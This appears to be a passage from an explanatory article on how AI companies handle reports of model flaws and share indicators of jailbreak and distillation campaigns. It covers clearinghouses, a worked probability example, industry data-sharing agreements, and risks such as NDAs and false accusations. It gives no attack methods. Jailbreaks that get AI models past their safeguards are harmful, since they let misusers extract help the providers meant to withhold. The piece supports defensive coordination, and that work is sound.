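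The companies that receive these reports also grade them, and have a reason to play down embarrassing ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn every affected company and give them a limited time to fix the problem before publication. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to that centre, but the tool still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

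### Sharing indicators between providers

An attack campaign spread over several companies may look minor to each of them. Suppose the starting probability of an attack is 1%, and three providers each hold one clue, with a likelihood ratio of 10, that the same operator is responsible. Each clue alone raises the probability to about 9%. If the clues are independent, all three together raise it to about 91%, which is above even the hypothetical threshold for a public accusation.

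Different companies also see different parts of a campaign. An API aggregator knows which of its customers sent a request, while the model's provider may see only the aggregator. A cloud platform may hold the payment details. The September advisory therefore recommends that all three share information.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Frontier Model Forum has already arranged an agreement for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to exchange jailbreak data and defences. They want members to publish how much they use the agreement. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share new safeguards for officials to test.

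Wider cooperation is harder because the companies compete, and their evidence includes private customer data and clues to their detection methods. SecureWorld notes that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise the exchange or what legal protection participants would have. An aggregator that earns money from a suspicious customer may also not want to identify it. In April, the White House promised to share information about distillation attacks and help companies coordinate, but Lawfare found its specific commitments underwhelming.

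Non-disclosure agreements are another obstacle. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but a researcher who reports it through a restrictive bounty programme may not be free to warn the other companies.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists an honest company's payment card or network address as suspicious, that company could lose access to every major model at once. Providers could reduce this risk by sharing the reason for each suspicion and how confident they are, and by removing entries after successful appeals. Each recipient should look for its own evidence before banning anyone.
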